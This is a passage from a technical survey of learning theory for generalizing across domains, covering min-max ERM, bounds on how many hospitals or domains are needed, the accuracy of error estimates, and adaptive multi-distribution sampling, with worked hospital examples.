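Dwork, Hu and Shao ask whether a learner could beat the lower bound by using unlabelled patients from the new domain to adjust its hypothesis. Unlabelled patients would not help at the rare clinics, because the patients look the same whether all or none of them are ill. They might help against the general construction, where dilution changes the mix of patients as well as their labels. Extra labelled data from the observed domains cannot replace observing more domains either. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu later greatly reduced the number of labelled examples needed, but the number of domains in their guarantee still has to grow with G.

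### The role of the universally good hypothesis

The 1/γ scaling in both bounds depends on the assumption that some hypothesis in H works on every domain. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, drop this assumption and measure the average error over domains. They prove that, in the worst case, coming within ε of the best possible average error requires on the order of 1/ε² domains, even with unlimited data from each.

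In the hard cases, the correct label for an input varies from domain to domain, so observing a new domain is like tossing a slightly biased coin once more. Finding the direction of a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² tosses. When some hypothesis does well on every domain, the learner only has to rule out hypotheses that do well on the observed domains by chance, and the number of domains needed is proportional to 1/γ.

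Wang, Wu and Zhang also varied the number of domains in an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour predicted the label to a different degree in each training domain and was useless in the test domain. The accuracy of pooled ERM on the test domain rose from 67.0% with four training domains to 72.8% with 12, and then only to 74.4% with 192. The highest achievable accuracy was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. The experiment had only one test domain, so it cannot measure a bad-domain rate, but it suggests that a dozen or so training domains may be enough to get most of the benefit on a simple problem.

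### How large G can be for a given VC dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that a class with VC dimension d has G = O(d log(1/α)) for any threshold and any domains. The idea is that shattering many domains requires many hypotheses that differ noticeably from one another, and a class of small VC dimension does not contain that many.

Suppose H shatters k domains, with one hypothesis for each of their 2ᵏ subsets. If one hypothesis is good on a domain and another is bad there, their errors differ by more than α, so their predictions differ on more than a fraction α of its patients. The published proof uses on the order of k/α² examples from each domain, enough to distinguish all 2ᵏ hypotheses. It then applies the Sauer-Shelah-Perles lemma to the combined k²/α² examples.

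Followed through, this count yields only O(d log(d/α)), because the number of examples grows with the square of k. A small change removes the extra log d. Instead of all 2ᵏ sets of domains, take 2^(k/6) sets, any two of which differ on at least a quarter of the domains. A standard result about error-correcting codes says that so many exist. Two of the corresponding hypotheses then disagree on more than a fraction α/4 of the patients in an equal mixture of the k domains. About k/α examples from this mixture are enough to include, for every pair of hypotheses, an example on which they disagree. The lemma then gives

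2^(k/6) ≤ (ek/(αd))^d,

which forces k/d to be of order log(1/α). With α = 0.05, the inequality allows at most about 72 domains per unit of VC dimension, and halving the margin raises this to about 78.

G can grow like this even for cut-off rules on a line, where d = 1. In one example hospital, half of the patients have a reading of 0, and 10% of those are ill. The rest have readings spread evenly over 1, 2, …, m, with m odd. Patients with odd readings are all ill and patients with even readings are all healthy. Each time the cut-off moves up by one, the rule changes its answer for a single reading, so the error alternates between 0.3 − 1/(4m) and 0.3 + 1/(4m).

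Stretching or shrinking the gaps between readings can make a hospital follow any chosen sequence of good and bad verdicts as the cut-off rises. With k hospitals and 2ᵏ cut-offs numbered in binary, the verdict at the jth hospital can therefore follow the jth digit. Every combination of verdicts then occurs, so the cut-off rules shatter all k hospitals. However, a hospital with up to 2ᵏ changes of verdict can have swings of only about 1/2^(k+2) around 0.3, and these have to exceed the margin. A margin of 0.01 allows four hospitals, and a margin of 0.001 allows seven. For VC dimension d, the same construction on d separate lines, each with its own cut-off, gives d times as many hospitals.

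Real hospitals do not have patients like these. In the earlier example, the error falls steadily as the cut-off approaches the hospital's true value t and rises steadily beyond it, so G is 2 no matter how small the margin is.

The upper bound also implies that every PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct) class is learnable across domains, provided it contains a universally good hypothesis. A class is PAC-learnable if some finite number of examples, the same for every domain, is enough to learn it on a single domain. This holds exactly when d is finite. When d is finite, G is also finite for every positive margin, so min-max ERM needs only finitely many domains and finitely many examples from each.

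The margin matters here. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study a similar problem without one. Their predictors return a set of possible labels, and a domain counts as bad if, for at least one label, the set too often omits that label for people who have it. For linear predictors with two or more input features, the resulting VC dimension over domains is infinite, although the ordinary VC dimension is finite. Tsibulsky and colleagues get a finite answer by restricting the domains instead. If the inputs with a given label follow a normal distribution whose covariance has the same shape in every domain, the number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

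### When few domains are enough

The bound in terms of d allows for the worst possible family of domains. If the domains resemble one another, G can be much smaller. A natural measure of resemblance is the H-divergence, which Dwork, Hu and Shao define as the largest difference that any hypothesis shows between two domains:

d_H(D, D′) = sup over h in H of |err(h, D) − err(h, D′)|.

If this divergence is at most α for every pair of domains, G is at most 1, because H can shatter two domains only if it contains a hypothesis with error below τ − α on one and above τ on the other, and those errors differ by more than α. In the hospital example, the divergence is the difference in t divided by 10, which gives the half-unit condition found earlier.

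One observed domain is then enough, since a hypothesis with error below τ − α there has error below τ everywhere. But G = 1 does not by itself guarantee that one domain is enough. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, one acceptable on every domain and the other perfect on 90% of domains and useless on the rest. G is again 1, because two hypotheses cannot shatter two domains. Yet min-max ERM chooses the second hypothesis until it observes a domain where that hypothesis fails, and observing one with 95% probability takes 29 domains.

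When the domains fall into several clusters, a covering number bounds G. Dwork, Hu and Shao use a weaker divergence, which considers only hypotheses whose error is at most τ on at least one of the two domains. If every domain in the family lies within α/2 of one of N reference domains, then G ≤ N. This is because a hypothesis with error below τ − α on one domain in a cluster has error below τ − α/2 on the reference domain, and therefore below τ on every other domain in the cluster. A shattered set can therefore contain at most one domain per cluster.

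The covering bound can be far too high. If t ranges from 0 to 10 and α = 0.05, each reference hospital covers half a unit, so N = 20, although G = 2. Halving the margin doubles N but does not change G. Theorem 4.1 also does not require the observed domains to cover the family. Dwork, Hu and Shao mention an earlier method by Deng and colleagues whose guarantee for unseen domains did require this.

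The other example of a small cover is a set of hospitals that differ only in their mix of patients. The same rule assigns labels to patients at every hospital, and no type of patient is more than R times as common at one hospital as at another. The error of a hypothesis can then differ by a factor of at most R between hospitals, so the weaker divergence is at most (R − 1)τ. With R = 1.2 and τ = 0.3, this is 0.06. This bound depends on the restriction to errors near or below τ. A hypothesis could have errors of 0.5 and 0.6 at two such hospitals, which differ by more than 0.06, but both errors are unacceptable anyway.

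The definition of shattering gives a more generous condition. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, shattering two hospitals requires an error above 0.3 at one and below 0.2 at the other, a ratio of more than 1.5. So G is at most 1 whenever R ≤ 1.5. Neither condition helps if the new hospital has a type of patient that the others lack, or if the same symptoms indicate different diseases in different places.

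### Obstacles to using the formula

These theorems leave the constants open, so a hospital network could not use them to calculate how many members to recruit. For cut-off rules with G = 2, and with γ and δ both at 5%, the inequalities in the lower-bound proof require at least 11 domains, while the proof of Theorem 4.1 gives about 20,000.

G is also hard to compute. It equals the VC dimension when every domain consists of a single input with label 1, because each hypothesis then has error 0 or 1 on each domain, and shattering domains is the same as shattering inputs. A general method for computing G would therefore also compute VC dimensions. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, studies how hard this is for a finite class given as a table of every hypothesis's answer on every input. For a table of size N,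 the VC dimension is at most of order log N, so an algorithm that always outputs 1 is off by at most that factor. Manurangsi proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor, assuming that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve even approximately.

In real applications, G is also hard to estimate because it depends on unobserved domains. Finding a shattered set among the observed domains proves that G is at least the size of that set, but no sample of domains can prove by itself that G is small. The bound O(d log(1/α)) avoids this problem when d is small. For a neural network with millions of weights, d is typically in the millions as well, so the bound requires millions of domains.

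The theorem also requires the learner to fix H before seeing the data. A richer class is more likely to contain a universally good hypothesis, but adding hypotheses never lowers G and may raise it. Dwork, Hu and Shao leave open how best to choose between classes. A learner could list ten classes in advance and divide δ among them, as with thresholds, but comparing their guarantees would require the value of G for each class.

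Holding back some domains avoids the problem. The learner can use the training domains to pick one hypothesis from each of the ten classes, and test these ten on fresh domains drawn from P. The finite-class formula then applies to just these ten hypotheses, regardless of the classes they came from. If there are 106 fresh domains and the errors on them are known accurately, any of the ten that passes all 106 has a bad-domain rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. With only six domains, the most in any data set of the benchmark collection DomainBed, a single hypothesis that passed all six could still fail on up to 39% of domains at the same level of confidence.

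## How accurate must the error estimate on each domain be?

All the domain counts so far assume that the learner can measure the error of every hypothesis on each observed domain to within some ε. Because of this inaccuracy, the last condition of Theorem 4.1 requires the universal hypothesis h* to have error at most τ − α − 2ε, rather than τ − α.

### Where the 2ε comes from

Let u be the largest true error of h* on the observed domains, and suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth. With all maxima taken over the observed domains,

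max err(ĥ, Dᵢ) ≤ max êrr(ĥ, Dᵢ) + ε
≤ max êrr(h*, Dᵢ) + ε
≤ max err(h*, Dᵢ) + 2ε = u + 2ε.

The top line replaces the true errors of ĥ with their estimates, which adds ε to the bound. The next line adds nothing, because min-max ERM returns the hypothesis whose largest estimated error across the domains is smallest. The last line replaces the estimates for h* with its true errors, which adds another ε.

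If each domain's error estimate is accurate to within ε, the selected hypothesis can have a worst-domain error nearly 2ε above that of the best hypothesis, h*. With ε = 0.1, suppose h* has a true error of 0.2 on every domain but an estimated error of 0.29 on one of them. Min-max selection would then prefer a hypothesis with a true error of 0.38 and an estimated error of 0.285 on every domain, which raises the worst-domain error by 0.18.

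Only the first line needs estimates that are accurate for all of H at once, because ĥ depends on the sample. The last line concerns h*, which does not depend on the sample, so the estimates there need to be accurate only for that one fixed hypothesis.

This allows a smaller error term in the last line. By Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical error of a fixed hypothesis on m independent examples is at least ε below its true error with probability at most e^(−2mε²), and the same bound holds for being at least ε above it. Suppose there are a million hypotheses and ten domains, and a failure probability of 5% is split evenly between the two lines. With 3,962 examples per domain, no hypothesis has a true error more than 0.05 above its estimate on any domain, and no estimate for h* is more than 0.028 too high. The total loss is then 0.078 instead of 0.10.

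For the same reason, checking a hypothesis takes fewer examples than choosing one. A learner who has already chosen ĥ can bound its true error at all ten hospitals to within 0.05 using 1,060 fresh examples from each, however large H is.

### Labels per domain and in total

For a class of VC dimension d, Dwork, Hu and Shao obtain the estimates from

m = O((d + log(n/δ)) / ε²)

examples per domain. The n inside the logarithm comes from a union bound, in which each domain's estimates may fail with probability δ/n. The draw of the domains can also be unlucky, and Theorem 4.1 has a separate failure probability for that. In their related problem with set-valued predictors, Tsibulsky and colleagues split a single δ between the two, with half for the draw of the domains and δ/(2n) for the sample from each domain.

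Adding domains barely increases the number of labels, m, needed from each. Going from 10 domains to 1,000 adds only ln(100), or 4.6, to the numerator. The total number of labels is nm, so it grows slightly faster than the number of domains, n. In turn, n is roughly proportional to G/γ, and G can be as large as a multiple of d log(1/α). In the worst case, the total therefore grows roughly with d², so a class with twice the VC dimension can need four times as many labels.

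These totals apply to one method, and Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu point out that they are not a lower bound for the learning problem. Their rule avoids most of the labelling by tolerating failure on a small fraction of the observed domains.

The earlier example with hypotheses A (error 0.3 everywhere) and B (0 on half of the domains, 0.5 on the rest) gives a concrete number. If ε = 0.1, every estimate for A is below 0.4, and B has an estimate above 0.4 as soon as the sample includes one of its bad domains. With ten domains there are 20 estimates, each of which can be too high or too low, so we need

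2 · 20 · e^(−2m · 0.01) ≤ 0.05.

This gives m = ln(800)/0.02, or 335 examples per domain and 3,350 in total. Halving ε to 0.05 raises m to 1,337.

The learner needs far fewer examples if it only has to pick A. Suppose B does badly on five of the ten domains and all mistakes are independent. With 30 examples per domain, B's largest empirical error is no higher than A's only about 3% of the time. The guarantee requires about 300 more examples per domain because it puts all 20 estimates within 0.1 of the true errors and uses an inequality that holds whatever those errors are.

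### Dividing the gap between α and ε

Theorem 4.1 requires τ − u to be at least α + 2ε. If the acceptable error τ is 0.30 and the universal hypothesis has a worst error u of 0.20, that leaves 0.10 to divide between α and 2ε. A larger ε reduces the number of labels needed on every domain. A larger α never raises G and may lower it, so it may reduce the number of domains needed.

The table uses the worst-case bound G = O(d log(1/α)), with the number of domains set proportional to that bound and the remaining logarithms ignored. All quantities are relative to the top row.

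| α | ε | Labels per domain | Bound on G | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.0495 | 0.16 | 2.46 | 0.40 |

Moving from the top row to the next cuts the labels per domain fourfold and raises the bound on G by a factor of about 1.4. The total is smallest when α is about a tenth of the gap. But recruiting another hospital usually costs much more than labelling another patient at a participating hospital, which favours a larger α.

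The bound on G is also a poor guide to its actual value. For the cut-off rules in the earlier hospital example, G is 2 for any small α, so nearly all of the gap can be allotted to ε. For other hypothesis classes, reducing α can raise G sharply. Suppose there are 20 hospitals, and H contains h*, which has error 0.20 at every hospital, as well as, for every set of hospitals, a hypothesis with error 0.26 on that set and 0.31 on the rest. With τ = 0.30, reducing α from 0.06 to 0.02 raises G from 1 to 20, because an error of 0.26 then counts as good rather than as neither good nor bad.

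The split matters when someone is deciding how many hospitals to recruit and how many records to label at each. Once the data are collected, the sample size determines ε.

### Domains with unequal amounts of data

Hospitals rarely supply equal numbers of records. If the estimates on domain Dᵢ are accurate to within εᵢ, the same three steps give, for each observed domain,

err(ĥ, Dᵢ) ≤ εᵢ + maxⱼ [err(h*, Dⱼ) + εⱼ].

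The maximum runs over all the observed domains, so one poorly sampled domain can weaken the guarantee for all the others. Suppose H contains two hypotheses, nine hospitals supply 8,356 records each and a tenth supplies 149. By the calculation above, the accuracy is 0.02 at the nine and 0.15 at the tenth. If h* has error 0.20 everywhere, the maximum is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Adding each hospital's own accuracy gives a guarantee of 0.37 at the nine large hospitals and 0.50 at the small one. Without the small hospital, the guarantee at the other nine would be 0.24.

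The weaker guarantee reflects a real risk. If h* has an empirical error of 0.34 at the small hospital, then a rival with error 0.33 at the nine large hospitals and 0.20 at the small one can beat it. Patients at the nine large hospitals then get a much worse tool because of chance error in the small hospital's 149 records. The risk disappears if the error of h* at the small hospital is low enough. If it is 0.05, the sum is 0.20, below the 0.22 at the other hospitals.

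Leaving out the small hospital restores the guarantee for the other nine. But if the learner leaves out every small hospital, the remaining hospitals are a random sample from P restricted to large hospitals. The guarantee for unseen domains therefore covers new large hospitals but not the rural clinics that motivated the problem.

The learner can keep a poor estimate on one domain from weakening the guarantee on the others by minimising the largest value of êrr(h, Dᵢ) − εᵢ instead. For h*, each of these adjusted estimates is at most the true error on that domain, and therefore at most u. The adjusted estimates of the selected hypothesis are then also at most u, so its true error on Dᵢ is at most u + 2εᵢ. In the example, this bound is 0.24 at the nine large hospitals and still 0.50 at the small one. However, a domain with few records has little influence on which hypothesis is selected. Some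 group DRO training of neural networks makes the opposite adjustment, adding a term for small groups to offset overfitting on them.

In federated learning, many phones or other devices jointly train one model, and they usually have different numbers of examples. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, look for a model that does well on any mixture of the devices' distributions. If a mixture gives weight λᵢ to a device with mᵢ examples, the estimated error on the mixture has variance at most Σᵢ λᵢ²/(4mᵢ). This bound is largest when all the weight is on the device with the fewest examples, so a single guarantee for all mixtures depends on the smallest sample. When there are very many devices, Mohri and colleagues prefer to treat clusters of devices as the domains. Each cluster has more data, but its average error can hide poor performance on some of its devices.

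In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) criticise bounds that depend on the smallest sample, and they look for a separate rate for each domain. Their baseline takes m_min examples from each domain, where m_min is the smallest domain's sample size, so its error is of order √(log n / m_min). For convex losses, they improve on this by giving more weight to the losses of domains with more data.

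In one version, the weight is mᵢ/m_max, where m_max is the largest sample size. The loss on the largest domain then converges almost as fast as if the learner had trained on that domain alone. But the loss on Dᵢ is only guaranteed to approach m_max/mᵢ times the optimum of the weighted problem, so the guaranteed level is ten times as high for a domain with a tenth of the largest domain's data. This matters little, as Zhang and colleagues remark, if some model has a small loss on every domain, but it matters a great deal if the best worst-case error is 0.2.

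Another version averages larger batches from the larger domains and has an error of order (1/m_min + 1/√mᵢ) log n. If the smallest domain has 100 examples, every domain with up to 10,000 gets a rate close to what its own sample size allows. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) reports a rate of (log n)/√mᵢ for smooth losses under suitable conditions, when each domain is measured by how far its loss exceeds the best achievable there.

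### Why the largest estimate is too high on average

For a fixed hypothesis, the empirical error on each domain is an unbiased estimate of that domain's true error, but the largest empirical error generally overestimates the true worst error on average. It is always at least as large as the estimate on the truly worst domain, and that estimate equals the true worst error on average. If another domain's estimate sometimes exceeds it, the expected value of the maximum is higher than the true worst error.

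Take a hypothesis with a true error of 0.30 at every hospital.

| Hospitals | Patients per hospital | Average largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.42 |

The bias differs between hypotheses, so it can change their ranking. Compare the hypothesis that has error 0.30 at every hospital with one that has error 0.33 at one hospital and 0.10 at the other nine. With 100 patients at each hospital, the second hypothesis's largest estimate averages about 0.33, because the maximum almost always comes from the hospital with error 0.33. Min-max ERM will usually select the second hypothesis, although its worst true error is higher. The difference is only 0.03 here, and the 2ε bound already allows for mistakes of this kind.

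Choosing among many hypotheses creates a bias in the other direction, because the chosen hypothesis ĥ tends to be one whose errors were underestimated. The two biases need not cancel, so the worst empirical error of ĥ may be too high or too low.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022, *De-biasing "bias" measurement*) studied the upward bias in measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between demographic groups, such as the difference between the best and worst groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. All six measures they tested were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. They did not test the plain maximum, but the argument above applies to it too.

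Resampling the data does not solve the problem. Lum and colleagues repeatedly redrew the observed data to compute bootstrap intervals for the variance of accuracy between groups. When all groups had the same true accuracy, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance in none of 1,000 simulations, because redrawing adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. With a formula that subtracts both layers of noise, over 99% of the intervals contained it. There is no equally simple correction for the maximum.

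A learner can instead use half of the data to pick the domain that looks worst and the other half to estimate the error there. For a fixed hypothesis, this removes the upward bias. But the estimate is too low on average if the learner sometimes picks the wrong domain, because the true error there is below the maximum.

### When errors are near zero

The factor 1/ε² comes from the noise in the empirical error. For a hypothesis with true error p, the empirical error on m samples has variance p(1 − p)/m, which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance, so it gives a larger sample size than necessary if the relevant hypotheses make few mistakes.

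Suppose h* makes no mistakes on any observed domain, and the learner wants a hypothesis with error at most β = 0.02 on all of them. Min-max ERM returns a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample, so the earlier bound for a finite class with a perfect hypothesis applies to each domain, with δ/n in place of δ. For 1,000 hypotheses, ten domains and δ = 0.05, the bound requires m = ln(200,000)/0.02, or 611 examples per domain. Hoeffding's inequality requires 15,258, even if we use the fact that the estimates for h* are exact. Halving β doubles the first number but quadruples the second.

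Most cases lie between these extremes. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu use a classical result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that covers them all. To separate hypotheses with error at most u on a domain from those with error above β, a learner can check whether the empirical error exceeds the midpoint (u + β)/2. Apart from a logarithm, the number of examples this takes is proportional to d + log(1/δ) times

Λ = β(1 − u) / (β − u)².

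Min-max ERM benefits from this without any change. If the test is correct on every observed domain, all the estimates for h* are at or below the midpoint. Since ĥ minimises the largest estimate, all its estimates are also at or below the midpoint, so its true errors are at most β. In the next table, the gap β − u stays at 0.02.

| Universal error u | Target β | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 50 |
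| 0.01 | 0.03 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 166 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 440 |

With a universal error of 0.20, the same gap requires about nine times as many examples as with a perfect universal hypothesis. At that error, halving the gap nearly quadruples Λ, which is the slow rate again. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that a factor of this form is unavoidable in the worst case for their comparative guarantee, in which the learner must match the worst hypothesis among those with error at most β on every observed domain.

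The number of samples min-max ERM needs from each domain therefore falls furthest below 1/ε² when some hypothesis is almost perfect on every domain, which is also when pooled ERM is safest. If the best available hypothesis is only moderately good, min-max ERM needs close to 1/ε² samples from each domain.

The midpoint test also shows that the learner does not need equally accurate estimates for all hypotheses. With u = 0.20 and β = 0.22, an estimate of 0.45 for a hypothesis with a true error of 0.50 is off by more than the gap between u and β, but the learner still rules that hypothesis out. Only hypotheses with errors close to the threshold need precise estimates. A learner that draws the same number of examples from every domain in advance cannot concentrate its labels on the domains where such hypotheses have not yet been ruled out.

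## Can adaptive sampling reduce the number of labelled examples?

When every domain supplies the same number of examples, some of the labels are unnecessary. A few records from one hospital may be enough if it is nearly identical to another, or if almost every sensible hypothesis does well there. A learner that can decide after each batch which hospital to sample next can collect more labels from the hospitals where they are most useful.

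This reduces the total a great deal if the learner only has to do well on the n observed domains, a problem called multi-distribution learning. Let u be the smallest worst-domain error that any hypothesis in H achieves. The goal is a predictor h with

max over i = 1, …, n of err(h, Dᵢ) ≤ u + ε.

Here ε is the permitted excess over u, not the accuracy of an error estimate. Min-max ERM reaches the goal if every error estimate is within ε/2 of the true error, which takes on the order of dn/ε² examples in total. Adaptive methods need about (d + n)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and n = 50, adaptive methods need about 150/ε² examples instead of 5,000/ε², or an average of 3/ε² per hospital instead of 100/ε².

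The learner has to be free to choose which domains to sample from. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* that dn/ε² examples are unavoidable in the worst case when the data set is fixed in advance.

### Fit the average, then test each domain

The idea is simplest when some hypothesis in H makes no errors on any domain, so that u = 0. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) introduced this case. The learner first fits a hypothesis to an equal mixture of all the domains, until its average error is at most ε/2. Its error can then exceed ε on fewer than half of the domains. The learner tests the hypothesis on fresh examples from each domain, sets aside the domains where it passes, and repeats the process with the rest. With 50 hospitals, this takes at most six repetitions if the tests are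 reliable.

The number of examples needed for fitting depends on d but not on n, because a mixture of 50 hospitals is still a single distribution. The hypothesis is already fixed when testing begins, so the number needed for testing depends on n but not on d. The total therefore adds d and n rather than multiplying them. When u = 0, both steps have the fast rate, and the total is about (d + n)/ε.

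Each hospital can then use the hypothesis that passed its own test. Blum and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the overhead, which is the ratio of the total number of examples to the number a single domain would need. They prove an overhead of O(ln n) if different domains may use different hypotheses, and O(ln² n) if all must share one hypothesis.

The scheme gives a weaker guarantee when u is positive. If u = 0.2, a hypothesis with an average error of 0.2 could have an error of 0.4 on half of the domains and zero on the rest. If the learner set aside the domains with zero error, it would still lack a good hypothesis for the others, and refitting to those alone could greatly increase the error on the domains it had set aside.

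### A game between two players

Later methods treat the problem as a game. One player, the adversary, puts weights on the domains, and the other, the learner, responds with a hypothesis. A typical version goes as follows:

1. Give each of the n domains the weight 1/n.
2. Fit a hypothesis to the mixture of domains with the current weights.
3. Estimate the error of this hypothesis on each domain, multiply the domain's weight by exp(η × error), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The number η sets the step size.
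4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and return a predictor that picks one of the T fitted hypotheses at random.

Suppose there are two hospitals and H contains three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Error at the city hospital | Error at the rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| K | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| L | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, J and K both have a weighted error of 0.30, against 0.35 for L. If the learner picks J and η = 0.5, the rural hospital's weight rises to 0.55, and the weighted errors become 0.32 for J and 0.28 for K. The learner therefore picks K in the next round, which makes the weights equal again. The learner keeps alternating between J and K, and the final predictor uses each half of the time. Its expected error is 0.30 at both hospitals, which is lower than the 0.35 of L, which min-max ERM would choose.

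Two facts explain why the game works in general. The hypothesis from each round has a weighted error of at most u, apart from estimation error, because the best hypothesis in H has an error of at most u on every domain and therefore on every mixture of them. The second fact concerns the weight update, which goes by the names Hedge and multiplicative weights. If a domain's error stayed above the weighted average for long, its weight would grow until it dominated that average. The standard bound, which Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, also uses, implies that for every domain

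average error over the T rounds ≤ average weighted error over the T rounds + 2√(ln n / T).

The random predictor therefore has an expected error of at most u + 2√(ln n / T), plus estimation error, on every domain. With 50 domains, the second term falls to 0.1 after about 1,565 rounds.

### From many rounds to few examples

A learner that draws fresh examples in every round needs about (d + n)/ε² examples per round for about 1/ε² rounds. The total is about (d + n)/ε⁴, which can exceed dn/ε². Most of the progress since 2017 has come from removing the extra factor of 1/ε².

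In 2022, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *On-Demand Sampling*, removed it for finite classes. In their algorithm, the learner does not refit a hypothesis in each round but keeps a weight for every hypothesis. A single example from the current mixture is enough to update all these weights, since it shows which hypotheses get that example right. Updating the domain weights takes one example from each domain, but the algorithm uses the same n examples for n rounds. A block of n rounds therefore costs only 2n examples. The individual estimates are extremely noisy, but the noise averages out over the game. The total is of order

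(log|H| + n log(n/δ)) / ε²,

and Haghtalab and colleagues prove a lower bound of nearly the same form.

Infinite classes were harder. Haghtalab and colleagues replaced H with a finite set of representative hypotheses, but finding that set took about dn/ε further examples. Awasthi and colleagues avoided the product dn, but their bound included a term d/ε⁴. In 2023 they posed as an open problem whether (d + n)/ε² was achievable.

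They also found that if the sequence of domains is arbitrary, a learner that must respond to each in turn may need on the order of dn/ε² examples to keep its average excess error below ε. A proof that fewer would suffice therefore had to use the fact that the adversary's weights follow from the learner's own errors.

Peng solved the problem, as did Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) independently in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. Peng reduces the number of rounds, which is proportional to the square of the spread between the largest and smallest errors in a round. To narrow this spread, Peng first runs a cruder version of the algorithm to find hypotheses whose errors are at most about u + √ε on every domain. A filtering step then makes it safe to treat errors far below u as u − √ε. This reduces the spread from 1 to 2√ε, and the total number of labelled examples from (d + n)/ε⁴ to (d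 + n)/ε³. Repeating the process with the improved algorithm in place of the crude one lowers the exponent to 8/3, then 5/2, and so on towards 2.

Zhang and colleagues instead reuse examples. Their algorithm keeps a growing pool of data for fitting, to which each domain contributes in proportion to the largest weight it has had so far. The pool must give accurate estimates for every hypothesis and every weighting that might come up, so its size depends on d + n rather than on d alone. Its size is also proportional to the sum of all the domains' largest weights. If each of 50 domains had nearly all the weight at some point, this sum would be close to 50 and the saving would disappear.

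The main part of the proof shows that the sum grows only with powers of logarithms. A domain's weight takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight domains can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, and the game lasts only about log(n)/ε² rounds, so only about log n domains can reach 1/4. Smaller weights need a more careful count, which groups domains whose weights rise at the same time.

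The next table shows the leading terms for d = 100 and n = 50, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Leading terms | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from all domains | dn/ε² | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + n)/ε² + dn/ε | 65,000 | 2 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + n/ε² | 1,005,000 | 10 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + n)/ε² | 15,000 | 1.5 million |

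Peng's bound has the same leading terms as the bound in the last row, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n/ε. The two methods differ more in computing time. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs only a routine that performs ERM on weighted data, whereas Peng's takes exponential time even with such a routine.

The proven constants are much less favourable than the table suggests. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, 50 domains, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues uses about 92 million examples when run for the number of rounds they specify. Sampling equally from all domains requires about 770,000 in total, by Hoeffding's inequality. With these constants, the adaptive guarantee can need fewer examples only if there are more than 324 domains. The algorithm may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but the theory alone does not show that a network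 of 50 hospitals would save any labels.

Constant switching between hospitals may also be impractical. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, limit the number of times the learner can examine its data and request more. When u = 0, the smallest possible number of labelled examples with r batches is approximately d·n^(Θ(1/r))/ε, so a few batches give much of the saving. For positive u, they achieve the near-optimal (d + n)/ε² with about √n batches, ignoring logarithms. Their lower bounds suggest that using far fewer batches would require a different kind of algorithm.

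### Why the predictor is random

The game guarantees a low expected error on each domain, where the expectation includes the random choice of hypothesis. In the two-hospital example, if the hospitals draw J or K afresh for every patient, each has an error rate of 0.30. If they draw once and keep the result, one hospital has an error rate of 0.50.

Haghtalab and colleagues state their theorem in a stronger form, as a bound on the expected value of the worst error. The game does not guarantee this bound. In the example, the worst error is 0.50 whichever hypothesis comes up, although u = 0.35.

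The gap can be much larger. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) describes n domains, each consisting of a single input, and n hypotheses, each wrong on exactly one of these inputs. A random choice among the hypotheses has an expected error of 1/n on every domain, or 2% for n = 50, but each hypothesis alone has an error of 100% on one domain.

In this case, a majority vote of the hypotheses is right everywhere. In general, the vote is wrong on an example only if at least half of the hypotheses are wrong on it, so its error on any domain is at most twice the expected error of the random predictor. This works well if u is close to zero, but with u = 0.2 the vote's error is only guaranteed to be at most about 0.4.

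Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some classes and domains, any algorithm that returns a single hypothesis from H needs on the order of dn/ε² examples, even if it samples adaptively. Min-max ERM returns such a hypothesis, so changing how it collects data cannot always achieve the full reduction in labelled examples.

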